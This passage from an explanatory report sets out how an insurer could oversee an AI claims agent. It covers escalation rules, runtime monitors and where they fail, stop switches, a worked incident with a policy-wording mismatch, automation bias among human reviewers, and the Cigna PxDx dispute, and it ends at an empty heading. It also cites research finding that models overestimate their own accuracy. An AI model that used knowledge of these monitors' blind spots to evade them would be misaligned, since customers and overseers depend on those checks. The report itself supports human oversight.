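Simpler alerts can also fail silently. Wu found 67 checks that had been running on empty text for months and reporting no problem. The remedy there was to break something on purpose and see whether the alert went off. The hypothetical insurer can do this every month in a copy of its claims system, using three test cases that should each raise an alert: a $3,000 payment, which is over the agent's $2,500 limit; an empty reply from the weather service; and a batch of 400 decisions in which 60 are denials.

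## Sending cases and alerts to human supervisors

A correct alert is no use if it goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, so the insurer has to decide in advance who receives each alert, how soon they must respond and what they may do. A doubtful claim should go to a reviewer, who decides it, while an alert about many claims should go to somebody who can restrict or stop the agent.

### Fixed rules for single claims

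The simplest way to get a claim to a person is a fixed rule that a program applies before the agent pays or writes to anyone. The hypothetical insurer could use four:

| Rule | Claims it sends to a person | How it can miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Any claim above $2,500 | The agent misreads the quote |
| Injury | Any claim that mentions an injury or illness | The customer writes only that she "went over on the wet tiles" |
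| Vulnerability | Customers who are seriously ill, or whose home is unsafe | The customer does not mention it |
| Denial | Every claim the agent proposes to deny | The agent keeps asking for documents instead of denying |

Such rules are easy to test, but their results depend on the facts they are given. *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) presents a prototype for underwriting business insurance. A language model extracts facts from an application, and ordinary code applies the strictest rules. In one scenario, a courier firm's main driver had three serious violations in three years, and the rule allowed at most one, so the code stopped the application and sent it to an underwriter. A stronger model given a single prompt missed the violations and quoted a premium of $5,200.

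The prototype correctly handled all six scenarios that had a strict rule, but only two of the four in which it should have escalated because of low confidence. Overall, it got 14 of 20 right, compared with 15 for the single prompt. The scenarios were invented and one expert set the correct answers, so these results are only suggestive. The code would have let the courier firm through if the language model had extracted one violation instead of three. An insurer can reduce this risk on claims by searching the customer's own words for terms such as "hospital" or "inhaler", as well as checking the field that the agent filled in.

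The reviewer also needs to know why the claim was escalated. Singh and Bhowmick's system sends the underwriter a fixed package that includes the broken rule, the agents' explanations, the audit trail and a recommended action, and it keeps tool calls in a separate log. For a water claim, the package should also include the deadline for a decision and any sign that the home is unsafe, because these determine which file the reviewer should open first.

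### When a review is worth its cost

Fixed rules ignore how likely the agent is to be wrong. A cost rule takes this into account by escalating a claim when:

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

At $50 an hour, a 12-minute human review costs $10. If a wrong payment costs $400, the agent should escalate any payment with more than a 10/400 = 2.5% chance of being wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the agent's estimates of its own accuracy are correct.

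Their proof also assumes that review always prevents the error. If reviewers catch only 80% of wrong payments, reviewing a wrong payment prevents $320 of loss on average, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 3.1%.

The error rate in the monthly sample was 2% for payments and 8% for denials. An average payment therefore has an expected loss of $8, slightly less than the cost of a review. If a wrong denial costs $900, an average denial has an expected loss of $72, so the insurer should send every denial to a person. Reviewing all 800 denials a month would take 160 hours, and the hypothetical insurer does not yet have the staff.

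This result depends on whose costs the insurer counts. The $900 is the customer's loss, while the insurer saves money on a wrong denial unless the customer disputes it, and most customers don't. An insurer that counted only its own costs could conclude from the same formula that it should never review a denial.

To apply the rule, the insurer needs an error probability for each claim. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, using a score that predicts whether the model is right and choosing the threshold on held-out cases. For claims, *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) lists when confidence scores should trigger human oversight as a question for future research. An insurer would have to set its own threshold using claims that its reviewers have already checked.

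### Letting the agent decide when to escalate

Insurers can also instruct the agent to escalate when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models decide when to escalate. The four main tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model received a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, made a prediction, and chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate.

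The models differed widely in how often they escalated. GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once the hinted accuracy passed 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so only above 91%. Two other models escalated more than half the time even at very high hinted accuracy. A model's size or family did not predict how cautious it would be.

Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. An accurate overall estimate can hide errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

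Better instructions helped some models. When the prompt explained that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini's rate of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and more reasoning raised it to 87%. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 62% to only 64% with this information, but reached 79% when it could also reason at length. After extra training on how to calculate the expected cost, it was right almost every time. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% because it made up an accuracy figure and used it in an otherwise correct calculation.

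Loan approval is the task closest to claims, but it is a yes-or-no prediction, with no amount to calculate and no missing documents such as a plumber's report. The tests of different prompts also used a cost ratio of 4 to 1, far below the hypothetical insurer's 40 to 1. The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a claims agent would escalate wrongly, but they do show that an insurer has to test the exact model it uses and retest it when the supplier changes it.

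The insurer can use its own reviews to calculate error rates for each type of claim and have a program apply the cost rule. The agent should still be able to escalate claims for reasons the rules don't cover, such as two tenants claiming for the same carpet.

### Separate monitors

A runtime monitor is a program or model that checks the agent's work in progress and can hold back a decision. Any monitor that holds back decisions will reduce the number of wrong ones that take effect, even if it picks them at random. To show that a monitor works, the insurer has to compare it with holding back the same number of decisions at random.

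*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared a monitor that withheld suspect answers with withholding the same number at random. The agents used simulated tools such as calendars, weather services and medical records. The monitor withheld an answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini on 600 tasks, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random withholding would have reduced it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from how the monitor chose which answers to withhold.

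Those figures relied on a crude comparison of words with a reference text. Gurram then rescored the runs with a program that checked the tool calls and the values in the answers. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 tasks. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, whereas a random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Differences between the two runs explain part of this gap, but the monitor was not shown to do better than chance.

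The monitor's two checks performed very differently in the original scoring. In cases where the monitor withheld an answer because of failed tool calls, the agent had been wrong 85% of the time in the run without the monitor, compared with 56% overall. In cases where it withheld an answer because of unexplained numbers, the agent had been wrong only 24% of the time, partly because the check mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented values.

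The monitor also missed tool calls that were valid but wrong. When Gurram replaced an input with a wrong one of the same kind, such as a different city, the check for failed calls went off in 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% without the change. If an agent handling a claim looked up the weather for the wrong suburb, such a monitor would probably miss it. A program that compares the suburb in the tool call with the address on the policy would catch the error.

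The experiment used older models, and many of their tool calls failed because the software did not specify the required format. This monitor would have less to detect in a claims agent with better software, so the percentages do not apply to claims.

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes a team of agents that prepares data, builds a model of how many insurance claims customers will make, reviews it and explains it. A monitor converts the probabilities that the language model assigned to the pieces of text it produced into a confidence score for each step. A Bayesian network, which represents how the steps depend on one another, then combines the scores. In one example, most steps scored about 80%, while the whole workflow scored 55%.

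Combining the probabilities for each step is useful for claims. If an agent is 95% likely to get each of the facts, the coverage and the amount right, and its errors are independent, it is only 86% likely to get all three right. But the monitor's confidence score barely changed when the data was bad. Custers and Aslansefat ran three small models 10 times each on the original data and once on each of 20 altered datasets, with changes such as missing values or random noise. Average confidence stayed at 73% for Llama 2 and fell from 60% to 58% for Qwen2.5. Llama 2 had the highest confidence but detected only 45% of the alterations, while Qwen2.5 detected 90%.

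Custers and Aslansefat warn that their monitor does not prove an output correct. Their study covers pricing models, where a specialist can rerun the work before anyone uses it, and includes no claims decisions. An insurer would need to check whether low scores correlate with wrong payments and denials before using them to escalate claims.

### From flags to hours of work

Suppose the hypothetical insurer finds a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. At an error rate of 2.6%, 208 of its 8,000 autonomous decisions are wrong. The detector's output would be:

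| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 187 | 390 | 577 |
| Not flagged | 21 | 7,402 | 7,423 |

Only 32% of the flags concern a wrong decision. This share, called precision, falls as the agent improves. At an error rate of 1%, the same detector would raise 468 flags, and 72 of them (15%) would concern wrong decisions. A reviewer might conclude that the detector had become worse, although it would be as accurate as before.

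The flags are still worth reviewing, because a review costs $10 and the expected loss on a flagged decision is about $130, at $400 an error. The 577 flagged decisions include 187 wrong ones, compared with about 15 in a random selection of the same size. To prevent the errors, the insurer has to hold each flagged decision until somebody checks it, which also delays the 390 correct ones.

If each escalation and each flag takes 12 minutes, the monthly work is:

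(2,000 + 577) × 12 minutes ≈ 515 hours

The 400 random reviews used to estimate the error rate take another 133 hours. A less accurate detector, with the 89% and 85% rates that the grader in CXBench achieved, would raise about 1,350 flags, which would take 271 hours to review instead of 115.

### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose four reviewers provide 560 hours a month for escalations and flags. At 515 hours of work, they are busy 92% of the time. This may look efficient, but claims arrive unevenly, and a team with little spare time takes long to recover from a busy morning. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait:

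average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × (average review time / number of reviewers)

Here ρ is the share of the team's time in use, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If c is 1, a claim waits about 12 minutes of working time when the team is 80% busy, 35 minutes at 92% and two and a half hours at 98%. If a few files take hours, raising c² to 3, each wait doubles. These figures are approximate because the formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer.

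Above 100%, the backlog grows every month. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the calculation:

next backlog = max(0, old backlog + new work − capacity)

If escalations rise from 2,000 to 2,600 a month, the work increases to 635 hours:

| End of month | Backlog | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 hours | 4 days |
| 2 | 151 hours | 8 days |
| 3 | 226 hours | 12 days |
| 6 | 452 hours | 24 days |

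By the sixth month, the wait alone would exceed the 21 days that the NAIC's model regulation allows for a decision after proof of loss. The agent's average handling time could still look excellent, because the agent decides most claims within a minute.

Reviewers may respond to a long queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is rational, but the errors they miss come back later as extra work. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's reviewers cut each review from 12 minutes to 10. They would save 106 hours a month and seem to clear the queue. But if an extra 3% of the cases came back as 90-minute disputes, those would add 143 hours. The model is theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo do not test it on workplace data.

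The insurer could also escalate fewer claims. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) shows mathematically that the threshold for escalation should rise with the backlog, because each new case delays those behind it. If that delay costs $6, the total cost of a review rises from $10 to $16, and the threshold for payments rises from 2.5% to 4%. The paper also shows that the threshold should normally fall when the agent becomes less reliable. An insurer with a faulty agent therefore needs more reviews when its reviewers are busiest.

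Some reviews are mandatory, such as those of claims that involve an injury or exceed the agent's authority. Wang and Rachev prove that if this work exceeds the reviewers' capacity, then whatever the threshold, either the queue grows without limit or the company breaks its own safety rules. They suggest hiring more staff or turning work away. An insurer cannot turn away claims from people who have already paid for cover, so it needs more staff. The proof is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

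*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and tracking how long items have been in the queue and the number of approvals an hour. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This seems better than leaving each reviewer to decide how much checking to skip.

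*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires the system to block an agent's action by default when nobody can review the case in time. An insurer should then hold the payment or letter and move the claim up the queue, but it must not deny the claim because the review is late. Waiting can also do harm, for example when a flat needs drying out, so the hypothetical insurer reviews unsafe homes first, then claims near a legal deadline, then the rest in order of arrival.

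### Who responds to an alert

An alert about the agent's work as a whole needs a recipient with authority over the agent. The hypothetical insurer uses five levels, which are separate from its severity ratings for individual errors. This is one possible design, and a smaller company might combine some of the roles:

| Level and example | Recipient | Response time | Backup | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
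| **Watch:** document lengths change, denials do not | Monitoring analyst | 2 working days | Second analyst | Keep watching and record why |
| **Sample more:** the denial rate rises | Claims quality lead | Next working morning | Deputy quality lead | Review extra decisions of the affected type |
| **Lower authority:** several wrong decisions share a cause | Head of claims | 2 hours | Duty claims manager | Cut the payment limit, or remove a clause or all denials from the agent |
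| **Send all cases to people:** wrong decisions with no known cause | Head of claims | 1 hour | Duty claims manager | Let the agent prepare files but decide nothing |
| **Stop:** the agent changes a customer's bank details | Duty claims manager | 15 minutes, day and night | Duty engineer | Switch the agent off and cut its access to all tools |

If the recipient does not confirm the alert in time, the software should automatically contact the backup. Each recipient can take a milder action than the table allows, or pass the alert to a higher level.

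The response times are based on the agent's speed, about 10 payments an hour. A fault that affected every payment would produce two or three wrong ones in 15 minutes, and 160 if nobody responded for 16 hours overnight. For events that should never happen, a program can suspend the payment tool at once and then call the duty manager.

### Stopping the agent without stopping claims

The duty managers for claims, engineering and compliance can each stop the hypothetical insurer's agent without permission. The head of claims and the compliance officer must both approve a restart, because an unnecessary stop mainly causes delay, while after an unjustified restart the agent can send out more wrong decisions.

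The stop switch has to work even if the agent ignores instructions, so it should cancel the agent's access to the payment and letter tools rather than just add a line to its prompt. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that prevents the software from continuing. She writes about agents that write code, but the distinction also applies to payments.

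Some claims will be half finished when the agent stops. It may have paid a customer but not yet written the letter, so a handler who takes over could pay again. The software should list every open claim with the last completed step from its trace, and the handler should check the payment system before paying anything.

The insurer then needs enough people to review the claims. If the agent still prepares the files, reviewing 10,000 claims a month at 12 minutes each takes 2,000 hours, but the reviewers have only 560. If the agent is switched off, each review takes 20 minutes and the total is about 3,300 hours. Taking only denials away from the agent adds 160 hours, which one extra full-time reviewer could nearly cover. Finding the narrowest restriction that contains the fault is therefore worthwhile, as long as somebody has checked that the restriction does contain it.

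If the agent has to be shut down completely, the insurer could borrow trained staff from other departments and have a contract with outside adjusters, who need licences in many states. A simple program can still acknowledge new claims, and handlers can make emergency payments by phone. Legal deadlines still apply, so customers who have to wait should get a letter explaining why. The insurer should practise this for half a day each year, because handlers who have only checked the agent's files may be slow to open a claim from scratch.

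### A hypothetical incident with a new policy wording

On Monday 1 June, the hypothetical insurer introduces a new policy wording. Clause 4.2 excludes leaks from pipes under a floor, which the 2025 wording covered. The change applies only to policies that renew from June, so most customers still have the old wording.

The agent normally denies about 40 of the 400 claims it decides on its own each working day. From Monday to Thursday, it denies 50, 53, 52 and 54. No daily count exceeds the chart's upper limit of 58, but the cumulative sum passes its threshold of 5 on Thursday evening. The software sends a "sample more" alert to the claims quality lead, who opens it at 9:00 on Friday.

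**Diagnosis.** The lead first checks whether the claims have changed. The share of water claims is normal, and there has been no storm. She then groups the week's denials by clause and finds 57 under clause 4.2, where she would expect about eight. She reads 20 of them. In 18 traces, the policy tool returned the 2025 wording as the version in force, but the document search returned the new wording. The agent applied the new wording and read it correctly, so a reviewer who looked only at that clause and the denial letter would have found nothing wrong.

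**Containment.** At 10:30, the head of claims removes clause 4.2 from the agent's authority. About 35 claims a day now go to people, which adds seven hours of work, or roughly one full-time reviewer. The agent continues to decide other claims after an engineer checks that the search returns the right wording for the unchanged clauses. The insurer also pauses the deletion of old traces.

**Look-back review.** The insurer now has to find every customer whom the fault affected, including those who have not complained. A program compares the wording in force with the wording that the search returned on every decision since Monday. It finds 150 autonomous decisions with a mismatch, including three denials from Friday morning, and 14 escalated claims that reviewers had settled with the wrong text in front of them. People decide all 164 claims again from the original documents:

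| Group | Claims | Wrong outcome | Owed to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials by the agent | 56 | 48 | $43,200 |
| Payments by the agent | 94 | 9 (too low) | $2,700 |
| Claims settled by reviewers | 14 | 5 | $4,500 |
| Total | 164 | 62 | $50,400 |

Reviewing the claims takes about 55 hours at 20 minutes each. If the insurer had reviewed only the agent's denials, it would have missed 14 customers and $7,200. The insurer also searches the service agent's conversations and finds 22 customers whom the agent told about the new exclusion even though their policies had the old wording. Staff phone them and learn that three have leaks they had decided not to claim for.

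The program also checks the two years of stored traces from before June. It finds 31 mismatches from when the 2025 wording replaced the 2024 wording. The clause was the same in both, so every outcome was right.

This look-back was easy because the fault left an exact pattern in the traces that a program could search for. If a new model had instead started to interpret the clause more strictly, no program could have listed the affected claims. Reviewers would have had to reread all denials under the clause since the change and a sample of the payments.

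**Repayment.** The insurer calls customers with unsafe homes on Friday and pays the others within a week. Nobody has to appeal. A letter explains that the insurer used the wrong wording, gives the new amount and asks about any costs the delay caused, such as a hotel or interest on a loan. The compliance officer decides whether the insurer has to notify a regulator.

To correct the fault, engineers change the document search to use the version number from the policy tool. They also add a check that blocks the payment and letter tools if the two versions differ. This check would have stopped the first wrong denial on Monday morning, more than three days before the chart raised an alert. The pre-release test missed the fault because all its sample customers had the new wording, so the insurer adds customers with the old wording.

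In the restart test, the agent decides the 164 claims again, along with the 200 saved claims it runs every night, with the payment and letter tools switched off. It has to use the right wording every time and match the reviewers' outcomes on the 164. Engineers also feed it a deliberate mismatch to confirm that the tools refuse to act. Even if the agent uses the right wording on all 364 claims, its mismatch rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, and it could have another fault that these claims do not trigger.

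Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action. The insurer follows this for clause 4.2. For a week, the agent proposes outcomes and people decide. The agent then regains the authority to pay, and a reviewer checks the first 100 payments.

Denials under the clause stay with people. Under the cost rule, the agent should make them alone only if its error rate is below 10/900, or about 1.1%. To be reasonably sure of that, the insurer would need roughly 270 reviewed denials in a row without an error, which would take almost seven months at 40 a month. The agent's other denials have an 8% error rate, which is above the same limit, so the insurer should move those to people as soon as it can hire the reviewers.

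## Testing whether human reviewers catch the agent's errors

In the hypothetical insurer's June incident, reviewers who were shown the wrong policy wording settled 14 escalated claims and got five wrong. The insurer now sends more denials to the same reviewers. This protects customers only if the reviewers notice when the agent's proposal is wrong.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, began with older kinds of automation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice,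 from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not point out. A claims reviewer makes the first kind by approving a denial that the agent based on the wrong exclusion, and the second by overlooking an injury the agent never mentioned.

One of the largest measured effects comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

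| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how well they work with a real product.

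Pathologists did much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI estimate and could then change their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7% is lower than the radiology figures partly because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher.

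Test results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a regression estimated that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks.

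The few studies of people who review a language model's output are also mostly medical, and they point both ways:

- In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of the model's responses. They usually caught it, and cardiologists with the model made fewer errors overall. If the 6.5% comes only from their own reports, it leaves out whatever they missed.
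- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared.
- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (probably meaning the odds), while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice.

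People can also trust a model too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own.

There seems to be no published experiment on claims handlers who review an agent's proposals. They are experts doing their own job, so they would probably catch a larger share of errors than the radiologists did. But a claims agent writes a fluent reason for each proposal, which could make a wrong proposal more convincing. The radiologists were not given such reasons.

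### Rare errors, frequent warnings and lost skill

Reviewers may miss errors because errors are rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in images cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a claim file is a different task, but the result suggests that as the agent improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

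Alert fatigue comes instead from too many false alarms. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding them was often right, because many were irrelevant, but a doctor who dismisses nine useless alerts may dismiss the tenth without reading it. With the detector described earlier, only 32% of the hypothetical insurer's flags concern a wrong decision, so a reviewer could start clearing them out of habit.

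Over longer periods, reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree with the agent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced an AI aid for other examinations, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. An insurer can guard against the same problem by having every reviewer decide some claims without the agent's help. The 400 random reviews each month already provide this practice, if the whole team takes turns doing them.

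### What an override rate can mean

Many insurers will want to judge their reviewers by the override rate, because software can calculate it automatically, but this rate can understate how often the agent is wrong. In one month, the hypothetical insurer's reviewers change 60 of the agent's 2,000 proposed outcomes, or 3%. Other experienced handlers then decide all 2,000 claims again, without seeing the proposals or the reviewers' decisions, and find that 160 of the proposals, or 8%, were wrong.

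The reviewers therefore caught at most 60/160 = 37.5% of the wrong proposals. The share is lower if some of the 60 changes were mistakes. If only 45 changes corrected a wrong proposal and the other 15 made a correct one wrong, the reviewers caught 28% of the errors. In that case, 130 of the 2,000 customers got a wrong decision, 115 from errors the reviewers missed and 15 from errors they introduced.

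The same 3% fits very different agents:

| Wrong proposals out of 2,000 | Overrides | Most that reviewers can have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 160 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 600 | 60 | 10% |

A fall in the override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its work. Pressure from managers can also lower the rate. If naviHealth's staff risked discipline for straying from nH Predict's forecasts, as HEALTH CARE un-covered reports, a low override rate would have been weak evidence that the forecasts were right. A high rate can mean that the agent performs poorly or that reviewers rewrite correct letters to suit their taste, so the insurer should record changes to the outcome separately from changes to the wording.

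Redoing 2,000 claims at 20 minutes each takes 667 hours, more than the four reviewers work in a month, so the insurer will normally redo a random sample instead. If 32 of 400 sampled proposals are wrong, the 95% interval for the whole month is about 115 to 220 wrong proposals. The maximum share of these errors that reviewers can have caught is then between 27% and 52%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to rule out reviewers catching nearly every error.

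The result also changes which claims are worth reviewing. If reviewers catch only 37.5% of wrong payments, the cost rule's threshold for escalating a payment rises from 2.5% to 6.7%. Improving the reviews is a better response than sending reviewers fewer claims.

### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Time per case is the other measure that software can record automatically, and it is central to a dispute over the US health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, called a medical director, who signs the denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average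 of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said that doctors approved denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

One of the denied claims was a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer found it necessary, and Cigna paid. Appeals would bring few such errors to Cigna's attention. The company estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

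Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple matching software, not AI, and that it runs after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. On a separate fact page, Cigna says it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically and gives its doctors no incentive to deny claims. According to the company, denials under PxDx are less than 1% of all its claims, and doctors can resubmit a bill with a corrected code. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* also reports the company's statement that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, with no more than 50 sent at a time. We can learn little about the quality of that review from the 94% figure, because those claims never reached a physician.

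Members of Cigna's plans sued in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The case is still undecided. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. Courthouse News reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let some plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to members. He also ruled that reading the plan to mean it is enough that "a medical director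 pushes the button" contradicts its plain language. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true.

On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, Cigna's response is due on 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

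If the 1.2-second average is right, all 300,000 reviews together took about 100 hours. If reading a patient's file takes at least a minute, the doctors can have read at most 1.2/60 = 2% of the files, even if they spent no time on the rest. But the average doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. A denial that nobody read may still be correct under the policy if the list of diagnoses is right and the bill has the correct code. A long review doesn't prove that anybody was careful either, because the file may have been open on the screen while the doctor was doing something else.

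Speed targets can do harm even when reviews take minutes rather than seconds. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report the account of Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director. Day was correcting mistakes, such as the wrong name or body part, in files that nurses had prepared, and said her bosses told her to work faster. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. The target for a request for approval before treatment was four minutes, according to a copy of the article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Colleagues told Day that they could not do the job well in that time.

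The hypothetical insurer's average review time of 12 minutes could also include some reviews that were far too short. If reviewers approve 200 of the 2,000 proposals within 20 seconds, they can't have read a plumber's report and a repair quote in those cases. The insurer should look at the shortest times as well as the average and record which documents the reviewer opened. It can then send a sample of the fastest approvals to a second person.

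### Building seeded errors

The insurer can directly measure what reviewers catch by placing cases with known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Jarmak suggests testing an approval gate for coding agents as a failure experiment, and seeded errors apply that kind of test to the human reviewers.

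A good seeded case starts from a closed claim whose correct outcome two experienced handlers have agreed on. The insurer replaces the customer's personal details and introduces one error into the agent's proposal. For example, it might add the $400 washing machine to the proposal for a burst hose claim, or keep a correct quote but cite the exclusion from the wrong year's wording. The agent's explanation should sound as confident as it normally does. If possible, the insurer should copy errors found by the independent re-review, because reviewers have already shown they can catch the errors they reported.

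Reviewers can recognise a seeded case from small clues, such as a claim number out of sequence, an old photograph or a customer with no earlier correspondence. The insurer should also include some correct cases from the same source. Without them, a reviewer who has learned to recognise test cases could get a perfect score by rejecting every one.

The insurer should never put an error into a real customer's open claim, because the customer would be harmed if the reviewer missed it. It should create test claims for invented customers with no bank account, keep a hidden list of the claim numbers, and have the payment and letter tools refuse any number on the list. Engineers should check that the tools refuse these numbers before the first test claim enters the queue. A careful reviewer may phone the customer or a plumber named in the file, so the phone numbers there should reach the test team.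 The insurer has to leave test claims out of its reserves, deadline checks, error rates and reports to regulators.

### How many to use and how to read the result

The hypothetical insurer adds 50 seeded errors a month to the 2,000 escalated claims. At 12 minutes each, they take 10 hours of reviewers' time. They arrive at random, including late on Fridays and on the day after a storm, since attention may be worst then. Reviewers catch 30 of the 50:

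| Seeded error | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 15 | 14 |
| Wrong coverage reading | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong fact taken from a document | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. Four months of results at the same rate would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%. The insurer cannot use one month's results to rank its four reviewers, because a reviewer who catches 7 of 12 errors has an interval of about 32% to 81%.

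The 60% is also well above 37.5%, the re-review's upper limit on the share of real errors that reviewers caught. The seeded errors are probably easier to catch than real ones, and the mix of error types may differ. The insurer should use the re-review to estimate how many real errors get through, and seeded errors to track changes over time, compare review methods and find weak spots. Here, reviewers check the arithmetic well but often accept what the agent took from a document without opening the document themselves.

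Seeding more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise but also changes the work being measured. With 160 real errors in the queue, adding 50 raises the share of wrong proposals from 8% to about 10%, which probably matters little. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, the same 50 would more than triple the share, to 3.4%. Reviewers might then become more alert than usual. This would be good for customers, but the measured catch rate would no longer apply to months without seeding.

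### What seeding does to reviewers

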